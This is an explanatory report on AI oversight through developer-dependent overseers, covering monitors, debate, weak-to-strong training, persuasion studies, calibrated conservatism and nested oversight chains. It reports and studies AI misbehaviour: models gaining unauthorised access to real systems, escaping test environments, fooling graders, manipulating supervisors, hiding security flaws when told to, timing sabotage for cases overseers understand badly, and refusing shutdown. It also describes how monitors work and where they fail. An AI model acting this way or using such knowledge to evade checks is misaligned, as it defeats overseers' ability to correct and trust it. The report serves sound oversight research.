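# Controlling a powerful AI system through overseers that depend on its developer

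## The developer, the overseer and the system overseen

Companies that build powerful AI systems leave some of the checking to overseers, such as a second AI model that reads the first one's output, a member of staff who looks into alarms, or an outside organisation that runs tests before a release. In this report, the developer is the company that builds the AI system and sets up its oversight, and the overseen system is the AI being checked. The overseer is the person, organisation or AI model that does the checking, for the developer or for the public. It usually depends on the developer for its existence, authority, access or pay. Whether such an overseer can keep a more capable system in check is an open question.

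Economists have long studied a simpler, two-party version of this problem. A principal, such as the owner of a firm, delegates work to an agent, such as a manager, who knows more about it and may not share the owner's aims. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, applies this analysis to AI systems that plan and act with little human involvement. He doubts that the standard remedies (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) will work for agents whose decisions nobody can interpret and which work at a speed and scale no human agent has reached. Adding an overseer is an attempt to make monitoring work, but the overseer is also an agent. A developer that could not judge the system for itself must now decide whether to trust the overseer's account, which is not always easier than judging the system directly.

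### Why developers put something in between

The plainest reason is the volume of code to review. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic grants that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but reviewers still have to read those lines. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, a product announcement and so not a disinterested source, calls review a bottleneck. It reports that 16% of proposed changes at the company used to get substantive comments, and that 54% did once teams of AI agents read nearly every change.

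Developers train their systems partly by reinforcement learning, in which the system attempts tasks and receives a score for each. Each task comes in an "environment", and a badly built environment can reward cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by the spring of 2026 the company was making environments faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors already flagged suspect environments, but a person had to rule on each flag, and the faults came in faster than staff could filter or fix them.

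More readers would solve this if people could reliably judge what they read. Tallinn and Ngo (2022), in *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, gave an early account of why they often can't and what to do about it. They describe a kind of AI they call a delegate, which acts on request and makes its own decisions along the way but has no lasting goals outside the tasks people give it. Keeping it like that, they argue, takes continuous evaluation, more than a developer's staff can supply, so they turn first to end users, who could report misunderstandings or occasions when the AI acted without instructions. Developers could even penalise helpful actions that weren't part of the task, since it is much easier to see that an AI went beyond its task than to work out the long-run consequences of its actions.

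Tallinn and Ngo then explain why human evaluation will eventually stop being enough anyway. Experts in chess and Go already struggle to tell a machine's blunders from its brilliant moves, and the real world is much more complicated than a board game. Training can also teach a system to fool whoever grades it. In one early experiment, a person rewarded an AI for grasping a ball with a robotic claw, and the AI learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Tallinn and Ngo take their explanation from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The formal model of reinforcement learning treats reward as coming from outside the environment, but a human who gives rewards is part of the environment, so the system can raise its score by manipulating that person. Supervisors can punish the manipulation they notice, but the system still has an incentive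 to manipulate them in ways they don't notice.

Tallinn and Ngo's remedy is to have AI help supervise AI. A person can use AI as a supervision tool to extend their own judgement. In "recursive supervision", the person hands the judging to another AI, which a further AI might supervise in turn. Their main example of recursive supervision was debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite conclusions before a human judge. Debate works only if the debaters can find the flaws in a deceptive argument and the judge can tell which accusations are true. In 2022 Tallinn and Ngo still called recursive supervision speculative.

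### The overseers in use

The reward model, which scores another model's outputs in order to train it, is the overseer most deeply built into training. People rate a sample of outputs, the reward model learns to imitate their ratings, and it then grades the billions of steps that people could not watch themselves. Tallinn and Ngo note that early reward models needed surprisingly little human data. But when people stopped supplying fresh ratings, the systems in training eventually found unwanted behaviour that the reward model still scored highly.

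A monitoring model watches a system as it works and raises an alarm. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's own monitoring, which works in stages. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the fragment of text that a model produces at each step. They pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which use more computing power and read the whole sequence of actions, along with any available reasoning, for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The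 monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored work uses. In Tallinn and Ngo's terms, the detectors are tools and the investigators come close to being delegates, so the speculative form was at least partly in use by 2026.

Other monitors report to the person using the system. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one for systems that work alone for hours or days. This monitor follows the session as a whole, because each step can look acceptable even when the steps together add up to something nobody would approve. It can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

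Critics point out faults in finished output, and judges give a verdict on it. The automated reviewer that reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code is a critic. Anthropic ran it over the company's history and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website. The company measures its own progress with a judge, a Claude model that decides whether another Claude model's coding session succeeded. AI auditors actively search for problems. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists Petri, an open-source tool in which AI agents build test situations for other models.

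People also act as overseers. Staff rule on flagged cases, respond to alerts and review what the models escalate to them. Outside evaluators include METR, an organisation best known for measuring the length of tasks AI systems can complete, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that runs its own tests. Anthropic and OpenAI also assessed each other's models in 2025. But including a person does little to guarantee meaningful oversight. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) describes automated processes that include a human only to tick a box and leave no room for their judgement.

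### What the overseer depends on

"Dependent" covers several relations, and they do not fall on models and people alike.

| The overseer depends on the developer for | Supervising model | Employee | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Yes, if the developer built it | No | No |
| Appointment | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the developer commissions the work |
| Pay | No | Yes | Only if the developer pays for the work |
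| Access and information | Yes | Yes | Yes, for whatever is not public |
| Machines to run on | Usually | For most of the work | In part |

Training gives a developer some of the influence over an AI overseer that a salary gives it over an employee. The developer decides which verdicts earn a high score and can alter the model until it gives them. It has no such power over an employee, whom it can only promote, ignore or dismiss, and who can resign and talk to a journalist. If the developer bought a monitor from a rival company, the monitor would not depend on the developer for its existence, but most of the dependence would remain, because the developer would still choose the monitor, decide what it sees and decide when to switch it off.

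Almost every overseer depends on the developer for access. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines claims that Anthropic made in a risk report of February 2026. METR's evidence all came from Anthropic: a version of the report with five passages that the public version omits, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark where this material shaped its conclusions, so readers know roughly which parts to take on trust. Even an evaluator that builds a test environment on its own machines usually reaches the model through the developer's interface, which the developer can close.

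### Notice, report, act

An overseer stops misconduct only if several things happen in a row. It has to notice the misconduct, it has to report what it noticed, and the developer has to do something about the report. As probabilities:

chance of stopping misconduct = chance the overseer notices it × chance it reports what it noticed × chance the developer acts on the report

In a hypothetical case, if an overseer notices 90% of misconduct and reports 80% of what it notices, and the developer acts on 90% of the reports, then the developer acts on about 65% of the misconduct (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.65). Although each rate is fairly high, more than a third of the misconduct still gets through. Perfect detection would raise the total only to 72%, whereas reporting everything the overseer noticed would raise it to 81%. Money spent on improving detection may therefore be better spent on improving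 reporting.

Each probability is conditional on the step before, so the multiplication does not assume that the steps are independent. But all the probabilities must refer to the same misconduct. Multiplying a detection rate from clumsy, staged violations by a response rate from dramatic alarms will overstate how well the arrangement works, since subtle misconduct is probably both harder to notice and easier to dismiss. A correct alarm also does not count here if it arrives after the damage.

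An overseer can miss a problem either because it checks and fails to detect it, or because it doesn't check at all. After its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in outside tests, Anthropic acknowledged that its auditing before release had given no warning of such severe misalignment, meaning a gap between what a system pursues and what its developer intends. OpenAI concentrated its earlier monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which a model used tools, so that monitoring could not detect problems in the runs it left out.

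For a simple detector, reporting is hardly a separate step, because the detector sends an alert whenever a score crosses a threshold. Reporting becomes a separate step when the overseer uses judgement, as an automated investigator or an employee does, and can decide that something is not worth passing on. The overseen system might also get the overseer to take its side at this step. This is the central danger in the economist Jean Tirole's model, in which the agent can bribe its supervisor.

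Anthropic found that human reviewers had in some cases failed to act on the monitors' flags, dismissing them as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Where this failure belongs in the formula depends on who counts as "the developer". If the developer is the whole company, the monitor reported the problem and the developer did not act, but if the developer is only the company's management, a member of staff noticed the problem and did not report it. Manheim and Homewood describe the same ambiguity on a factory line, where quality control can count as a separate check on the machinery or as one part of a larger system. Either reading works if it is used consistently throughout a calculation.

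They also separate two ideas that many regulations blur. Control prevents failures before or during operation, while oversight detects and remedies them afterwards or at the level of governance. Oversight meant to prevent harm therefore needs some form of control, which the formula includes in its last factor. Developers can change that factor by choosing what happens when people hesitate. OpenAI's rule for critical alerts calls for a pause when there is doubt. Anthropic went further with a detector that blocks attempts to escape a test environment before they run, ends the task and only then alerts a person. The response no longer depends on anyone's report, but a false alarm now stops a task from being finished as well as taking up a reviewer's time.

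### Checking the system and checking the developer

So far the overseer has worked for the developer. It can also work for the public, in which case it examines the developer. The two jobs are easy to confuse because the same organisation often does both.

When an overseer checks the system on the developer's behalf, the developer has good reason to want accurate reports, including bad news. Its power to inspect, retrain or replace the overseer is then on the whole an advantage. It is harder to decide how far to use that power if the competence-control trade-off holds. This is the claim that an intermediary able enough to be useful is hard to control, and that tight control makes it less able. People within the company may also have different interests. For example, the team whose training run would stop may be less eager for an accurate alarm than the board is.

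When an evaluator checks the developer on the public's behalf, its dependence on the developer gives the developer power over the evaluation. A developer that withholds documents makes the evaluator less likely to notice problems, and a contract that let the developer veto publication would make the evaluator less likely to report them. The chance that someone acts on the report also changes, because action now depends on regulators, customers or legislators, who may have no power to pause anything.

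Events in the summer of 2026 show how the jobs mix. After the incidents in outside tests, Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models. It resumed them under a set of practices that it asked every organisation testing such models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt: sealed environments, explicit limits in every prompt, and live monitoring. These practices are hard to object to, given that the July incidents began with an internet connection that someone had left open in a third party's environment. But Anthropic, whose models were being tested, both suspended the tests and set the terms for resuming them. It also said that it planned to work with METR on an independent review, and by then OpenAI had published METR's review of OpenAI's own incident, as ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported. The developer can use such a review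 to learn how its system behaved, and everyone else can use it to judge whether to believe the developer's account. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's, would do both jobs.

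## Overseers weaker than the system they check

An honest evaluator who works inside the company and can read every document may still not understand what a much more capable system did. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods meant to let a weaker overseer reliably judge a stronger system. Each method gives the overseer some advantage to make up for the capability gap.

### Where a weaker overseer could have an advantage

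Checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Someone who could never fill in a hard sudoku can confirm a finished grid in a minute or two. This advantage disappears when a wrong answer looks right and no quick test exists. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Sinha and colleagues, who found that language models often failed to show what was wrong with subtly incorrect programs even when they could write correct ones from scratch.

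A long task may also break into steps small enough to judge one at a time. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) cites a finding by Lightman and colleagues that, in mathematics, feedback on each reasoning step worked significantly better than feedback on the final answer alone. But splitting a task only helps if a bad result must include a bad step. OpenAI built its monitor for long sessions because acceptable steps can sometimes add up to a bad result.

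In debate, one strong system tries to expose the flaws in another's case. Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018 and proved that, with perfect play, it lets a judge with limited computing time settle any question in PSPACE, a class that complexity theorists believe goes far beyond what the judge could solve alone. Real debaters don't play perfectly. One can make an argument so long and tangled that its opponent suspects a flaw but can't find it, and then the judge learns nothing from the exchange.

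The overseer may also see more than the final output, such as the internal activity and reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read. This helps only if those signals reflect what drives the system's behaviour, and training could teach a system to keep signs of misbehaviour out of them. But the system often has more information than the overseer. For example, an AI agent that has read a whole codebase knows much more about it than a reviewer who sees one change.

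### Strong models trained on a weak model's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether a weak supervisor could at least train a strong model well. They had no superhuman model to test, so the team, at OpenAI, let a small model stand in for the human. They trained the small model on correct answers to a task and had it label fresh examples, mistakes included. Then they trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. Their measure of success was:

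performance gap recovered = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak supervisor) ÷ (strong model trained on correct answers − weak supervisor)

For example, suppose the small model scores 60%, and the large one scores 80% after training on correct answers and 70% after training on the small model's labels. Training on those labels has recovered half the gap between 60% and 80%.

The team tried this on 22 language datasets, on chess puzzles and on the data behind ChatGPT's reward model, with models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The strong models consistently beat their supervisors. When a model at the level of GPT-2 labelled language tasks for GPT-4, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap, and nearly 80% once the team changed the training objective to favour confident predictions. The results were particularly poor on reward modelling,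 the task closest to oversight.

Burns and colleagues suggest that the strong model already knows how to do the task, and the labels only have to bring that knowledge out. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) offers a different explanation, that the student adds the teacher's knowledge to its own. A student with 60% accuracy can learn from a teacher with 70% and reach 75% if the two get different questions right. The paper's experiments paired four weaker models with three stronger ones on 15 of the same language tasks, and measured how similar each pair was before training to see whether similarity predicted the gain. The two explanations differ when the student already knows everything the teacher knows. The teacher's labels might still bring out that student's knowledge, but they could not add to it. A person supervising a superhuman system could be in that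 teacher's position.

### Weak judges and strong advocates

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) studied judging rather than training, using weak language models in place of human judges. They compared debate between two stronger models with consultancy, in which one stronger model argued for a single answer and the judge could question it. As a baseline, the judge answered alone. Earlier work had used one reading task in which the judge lacked information that the advocates had. Kenton and colleagues added mathematics, coding, logic and multimodal questions, where the judge might have all the information but still not reason well enough. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned the right or wrong answer to defend.

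That proviso makes debate look better than it should, because a judge who always believes such a consultant is right only half the time. A real system usually argues for the answer it rates most likely, so if it is right three times out of four, a judge who always believes it scores 75%. Kenton and colleagues also tested open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses its own side. As Recchia and colleagues summarise the results, debate then had no consistent lead in overall accuracy. Judges did better with debate when the strong model was wrong and worse when it was right. An overseer's job is to catch the system when it is wrong, so this result is better for debate than the overall figure suggests, although it also means more false alarms.

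A judge who hears only one side does worse as that side gets better at arguing. Recchia and colleagues describe experiments by Khan and colleagues in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which argue for a single side, and became less accurate as a result. Engels and colleagues found no such decline in debates as the debaters became more capable, though they kept question difficulty fixed.

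### What people do with the system's answer

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who could consult an unreliable chatbot about hard questions did substantially better than either the chatbot or people working alone. Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the data and found that, on the factual questions, people who went beyond a single exchange with the chatbot were less likely to get the answer right. People might have succeeded partly by answering the questions they knew and accepting the chatbot's answers to the rest. A team can beat both of its members this way without ever catching the chatbot in a mistake, but the gain shrinks as models learn what their users know.

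To remove this help, Recchia and colleagues chose questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In their first experiment, 192 people answered four two-choice questions each, first alone and then after a conversation with GPT-3.5, which answered exactly three of the four correctly. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model. Half the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers. Reading these arguments made no significant difference to overall accuracy, but these participants did better on the questions the model got wrong, much as the AI judges had with debate.

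The second experiment allowed far more checking. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also had a list of points to check, written by GPT-4, but it didn't help. Those with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. A separate group of ten people who never saw GPT-4's answers also scored 73%, and two of them outscored all 106 people who did. Ten people are too few to settle whether the answers helped, but these results give little reason to think they did.

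After their research, people were more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less in those cases, so the research helped somewhat, but not enough to turn them against a wrong answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people counted any detail they could confirm as support for the whole answer. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A $15 bonus for each correct answer, offered to the last 39 participants, did not prevent it.

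These accuracy figures can overstate how good a judge is. Someone who accepts every answer from a system that is right 75% of the time scores 75% without noticing any of its errors. Both experiments had people commit to their own answer first, but that was not enough to solve the problem. An overseer may defer to the system even without hearing its claim, because anyone asked to check whether a generally excellent system is well aligned can guess what it would say. Recchia and colleagues call this an implicit consultancy effect and say future studies should test for it.

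### A system that argues better than any person

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old models, and nobody had asked them to be especially persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested much newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The team, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, ran 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, a participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000.

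The AI models shifted opinion by about 14 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the debaters by 8.3. The debaters then had two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, an improvement too small to distinguish from chance. Experienced fundraisers did no better. In a further experiment with real money, Claude raised about 21 pence more per person for a charity than an unrelated chat did, while the fundraisers raised about 7 pence more.

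The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups they compared, the number of claims predicted persuasion better (R² = 0.89) than the number of accurate claims did (R² = 0.75). The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the other party had lied or made things up.

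It is uncertain how far these results apply to oversight. Policy proposals have no correct rating, and nobody paid the listeners to find mistakes or told them whether they were talking to an AI. An overseer would know it was talking to an AI and would be looking for faults. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked people again five to ten months later. But this later decline would not help if a reviewer approved a release on the same day as the conversation.

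When a human judge hears only the system's case, the obvious precaution is to limit how much the system can say and how fast. This is easy to do, and in the experiment it removed the AI's whole advantage over people, but the system was still as persuasive as a coached debater. Adding a second system to argue the other side might do more. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test that, and their results give a reason to worry about it. Debate relies on the true side having an advantage, but in their experiment false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, so an opponent would have to make the judge notice which claims were false.

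### Calibrated conservatism

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, ask much less of the overseers. In their scheme the system proposes several actions and gives each a score U for how useful it looks. One of the actions, a₀, is a safe fallback, such as doing nothing or leaving the decision to a person. Several weak overseers then score every action, and each action a incurs a penalty for how far their scores q differ from their scores for the fallback:

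Δ(a) = |q₁(a) − q₁(a₀)| + |q₂(a) − q₂(a₀)| + … + |qₙ(a) − qₙ(a₀)|

The system takes the action with the highest U(a) − λΔ(a), where λ sets how cautious it has to be. After each action, someone records the loss ℓ, from 0 for no harm to 1, and the scheme adjusts λ:

new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here α is the rate of harm that the developer will tolerate and η is the size of the adjustment. With α at 5% and η at 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 harmless actions to undo one harmful one. If harm came more often than one time in 20, λ would keep climbing until the penalty outweighed any possible benefit and the system did nothing but take the fallback. Overman and Bayati prove that after T actions

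average loss ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/T

where λ₀ is the starting value and λ̄ the value at which the fallback always wins. The second term shrinks towards zero as T grows. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, including one that an adversary picks.

The guarantee holds even if the overseers are bad at their job. They only have to score every other action at least slightly differently from the fallback, so poor overseers make the system overly cautious rather than dangerous. The guarantee also assumes that the fallback is harmless and that someone observes the loss after each action. The second assumption is hard to meet, because an overseer who can't spot a security hole before the code goes in may not spot it afterwards either. Overman and Bayati show that delays and random errors in the recorded losses do limited damage, but errors that all go in one direction, such as those from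 harm that nobody ever discovers, can loosen the bound by their full size.

They tested the scheme on 300 real software issues. For each issue, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a thorough patch, a middling one and a minimal one, which served as the fallback. About half the time, it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the thorough patch. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch after seeing it next to four random files from the project. The deployed patches contained flaws at close to the tolerated rate. To help judge how much the overseers contributed, the last column below gives the expected result of a rule that doesn't use their scores. It picks at random between the thorough patch and the minimal one, choosing the thorough patch just often enough to deploy the same share of flawed patches.

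| Tolerated rate of flawed patches | Flawed patches deployed | Issues solved | Issues solved by the random rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal patch | 0.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 15% | 14.0% | 16.7% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

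The scheme beats the random rule by at most about one percentage point, or three or four issues out of 300. If flawed and clean patches solve issues equally often, an overseer who recognised every flawed patch could have solved about 20% of the issues without deploying any flaws. So the ten overseers seem to have had little idea which patches were dangerous. Part of the reason may be the penalty, which counts any difference from the fallback, including a higher score for a better patch. The scheme's advantage over the random rule is that it reaches the right level of caution without anyone knowing in advance how often the system cheats. When Overman and Bayati raised the chance of sabotage from 20% to 80% partway through, the rate of flawed patches stayed within about two points of the target.

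In a second test, on text adventure games, the scheme cut ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward. In this test, the weak models supplied only the penalty, and another instance of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same model that played the games, counted the violations.

Overman and Bayati acknowledge that a long-run average is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. A developer can tolerate a 1% rate of clumsy patches but not of model weight theft.

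### The Oversight Game

Overman and Bayati's earlier proposal lets the system decide when it needs supervision. At each step, the system chooses to "play" (act on its own) or "ask", and the human simultaneously chooses to "trust" or "oversee". The human can change the action or shut the system down only if the system asks and the human oversees.

This sounds reckless, and usually it would be. It is safe under a condition on what each side stands to gain. Suppose that the value V of the game to each player has a part they share, Φ, and a private part U that depends only on what the other player does:

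V(system) = Φ + U(system), which depends on the human's choices

V(human) = Φ + U(human), which depends on the system's choices

Suppose that in some situation the system gains by playing instead of asking. Its private part hasn't changed, because the human's choices haven't, so Φ must have risen. The human gains the same amount from Φ, and can lose overall only if their own private part falls when the system stops asking, which would mean that being asked was worth something to them in itself. Overman and Bayati assume that it wasn't, and call this the ask-burden assumption. When both conditions hold, the human can safely let the system decide when to defer, because a switch to acting alone that benefits the system can't make the human worse off.

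The simplest way to meet the conditions is to give both players the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. The guarantee is then almost true by definition, but it is hard to give a powerful system the same aims as its overseer. Overman and Bayati also consider the case where each player's reward differs from the shared one by up to κ at each step. A switch from asking to playing that benefits the system can then reduce the human's total reward by up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on the next step's reward relative to the current one. At γ = 0.99, the value in one of their experiments, the loss can reach 400κ.

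In that experiment, a simulated agent had learned an efficient route across a grid before the researchers put lava in its way. The overseer knew which moves led into lava but not how to reach the goal, and could only substitute a random safe move. With training, the violation rate fell from about 15% to zero, and by the end both players were intervening at 28% of steps. A more realistic test used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant was given vague instructions, such as to place a first trade without being told the amount. One language model played the assistant and another played the human. After training, the assistant asked the human at 99.4% of risky points and 3.9% of safe ones.

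In both tests, the overseer was worse than the system at the task but could still act on danger once the system asked. On the grid it recognised every unsafe move, and in the assistant scenarios the rules made the outcome safe whenever the assistant asked and the overseer responded. Asking would help much less if a human overseer couldn't tell that an action was harmful.

### Systems that try to mislead

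Most of the systems in these experiments had no goal that misleading the overseer would serve, which matters most for the encouraging results. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues warn that a future system may model human behaviour so well that training on human labels teaches it to predict what people will say, including their mistakes. Their strong models may have been less able to predict the weak model's mistakes, and so less likely to copy them. In the conversations with GPT-3.5, people answered correctly 72 times although the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these cases they had drawn out contradictions, pieced the answer together from different questions, or both. In another 20 the model gave the right answer when they asked. Recchia and colleagues expect that just looking for contradictions would fail against a competent deceiver, which would keep its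 answers consistent.

Researchers mostly respond by making a model play the deceiver. They assign a consultant the wrong answer to argue for, or tell a coding agent to hide a flaw. Overman and Bayati describe AI control, a line of work in which one team designs safeguards and another designs attacks to get past them. This is a fair test of whether an overseer can spot a given deception, but it is less good at showing how well a model could deceive if it had practised on the overseer. Roger has argued that consultants should train against the judge, with the judge's belief as their reward, and Recchia and colleagues agree that such consultants would be harder to beat than the ones they used.

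The timing of deliberate cheating is harder to imitate. Flaws inserted at random appear in both easy and hard cases, but a system with its own reasons to cheat could wait for a case that its overseers understand badly. Calibrated conservatism would still limit the rate of recorded harm, but it would allow one harmful patch after 19 harmless ones, and its guarantee does not restrict which patch is the harmful one.

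Another reply is to test whether a model has the abilities that deception requires, such as stealth and awareness of its own situation. Phuong and colleagues argue that a model without them is unlikely to scheme successfully. This argument is reasonable for a weak model but becomes less convincing as the capability gap widens. Tests that instruct a model to commit sabotage also provide limited evidence. Overman and Bayati concede that their coding test can't replace measurements of how systems behave when not told to cheat, because those would require someone to establish after deployment what the system had done.

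## Chains in which each system checks a stronger one

Weak overseers do worse as the capability gap widens, so one plan, called nested oversight, is to keep each gap small. People check a system only slightly more able than themselves. If it passes, it checks a slightly more able system, and so on until the chain reaches a system that nobody could have judged directly. Each check is fairly easy, but people can make only the first one themselves and have to rely on all the others.

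### Armstrong's chain

The idea predates today's language models. In *Chaining God*, Armstrong (2008) proposed it as a way to design the moral system of an AI that improves itself far beyond human understanding. At each step, the AI itself and a chain of gradually less intelligent AIs, leading down to humans, would check whether the AI at the top was trustworthy. Armstrong admitted that the idea of limited humans guiding such a machine "seems ridiculous" but argued that it could work.

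Armstrong thought humans were clueless at predicting the consequences of certain decisions but good at judging whether those consequences are acceptable. So the top AI would predict where a given moral system was likely to lead, and people would accept or reject that outcome. Because they would see only the AI's forecast, they would rely on the chain for assurance that the forecast was honest. In the abstract of a talk on the same approach, Armstrong claimed that it reduces the hard problem of making an AI friendly to humanity to the "somewhat easier problem of trust".

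The Alignment Forum's *AGI Chaining*, a reference entry on the proposal, describes what happens if trust in the chain fails. If any AI in the chain declares itself untrustworthy, or anyone else declares it so, the chain should gather diagnostic information and start again from scratch. People should also start again if the chain passes its integrity checks but acts in an untrustworthy way. If the chain refuses to shut down and can enforce the refusal, people can only negotiate and hope. The entry concludes that "we're probably doomed" if the chain breaks invisibly.

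Starting again after a visible break can raise the risk of ending up with an invisible one. Suppose, for illustration, that a chain works 20% of the time, breaks visibly 60% of the time and breaks invisibly 20% of the time. A developer who gives up after one visible break runs a 20% risk of an invisible one. A developer who keeps restarting until a chain seems to work runs a 50% risk, because restarting removes only the chains that break visibly. The odds improve only if people learn something from each break that makes the next chain better, so the instruction to gather diagnostic information before restarting is important.

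Armstrong accepted large drawbacks. According to the Alignment Forum entry, each AI may improve on its creator only as far as the creator can still understand it, so development is slow, and every restart goes back to an AI simple enough for people to follow. The chain also learns only from the values people hold now, so he thought it unlikely to produce anywhere near the best possible future. He called the procedure "political and imperfect", political because the outcome would depend on decisions people made along the way, and imperfect because he was aiming for a very good, non-lethal future rather than the best one. If attempts kept failing, or an AI high in the chain reported that the checks were holding back progress, people could settle for what they had or accept an AI they couldn't trust. A developer with a competitor close behind might well accept an AI it couldn't trust.

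### Chains built by training

Armstrong's chain mainly inspects AIs. Two proposals from 2018 use the chain to train them as well. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei described iterated amplification in *Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts*. It works in a loop:

1. A person takes a question that is too hard to answer alone, splits it into easier questions, puts those to copies of the current model and combines the answers.
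2. A second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, so that the process can run many times without a person.
3. The current model trains on the answers that this whole process produces, until it can give them directly.
4. The person now has better assistants and can take on harder questions, and the loop starts again.

At first the model has learned almost nothing, so the person can answer only questions that need no help. The loop then extends what the team can do. The overseer is never really weaker than the system it trains, because a person with many copies of a model can do more than one copy can, though more slowly. This is an advantage over having a weak judge grade a strong system's work. But the method works only if questions break into easier parts and the model imitates the team faithfully.

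The 2018 experiments used five algorithmic tasks, with a program in place of the person. One task was to follow an item through a repeated shuffle. The program can split the question of where the item is after 64 shuffles into two questions, first where it is after 32, and then where an item starting from that place would be after 32 more. Each of those questions splits the same way, down to single shuffles.

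This example also shows how errors compound. The tree of questions has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 = 127 answers. If the model learns each kind of answer slightly wrong, giving every answer a 0.1% chance of error, the final answer could be wrong up to 12.7% of the time (127 × 0.1%). The final model has learned to reproduce the tree's answer in one step, so nobody could tell from its output where the mistake came in. The team could ask the same question in several ways and compare the answers, but this helps less if the copies all make the same mistake.

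Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. A developer first picks a task whose results people can judge, trains a reward model on their ratings, and uses it to train a system. The developer then picks a task whose results people can't judge unaided and has the first system help them rate the results. The developer uses these ratings to train a new reward model and, with it, a more able system, which helps people rate results on a still harder task.

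In computer chip design, for example, few people could score a proposed design fairly, but helper systems could estimate its speed, heat output and likely lifetime, and a person could weigh those estimates. The helpers don't have to be able to design a chip. The method relies on work being easier to judge than to do, and on the judging splitting into tasks that are easier than the original one. If the helper that estimates heat learned from careless ratings, every chip-designing system trained with its help will learn to exploit the same errors in its estimates.

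Both methods involve a person at every level, which is better than a chain in which people see only the first link. But at the higher levels, the person relies on what the assistants report to make decisions.

### Oversight as a rated game

None of these proposals estimated how often a chain would work. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to do so in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They point out that other dangerous technologies have numerical safety standards. American regulators want fewer than one death per 100,000 hours of flight and fewer than one case of core damage per 10,000 years of running a nuclear reactor.

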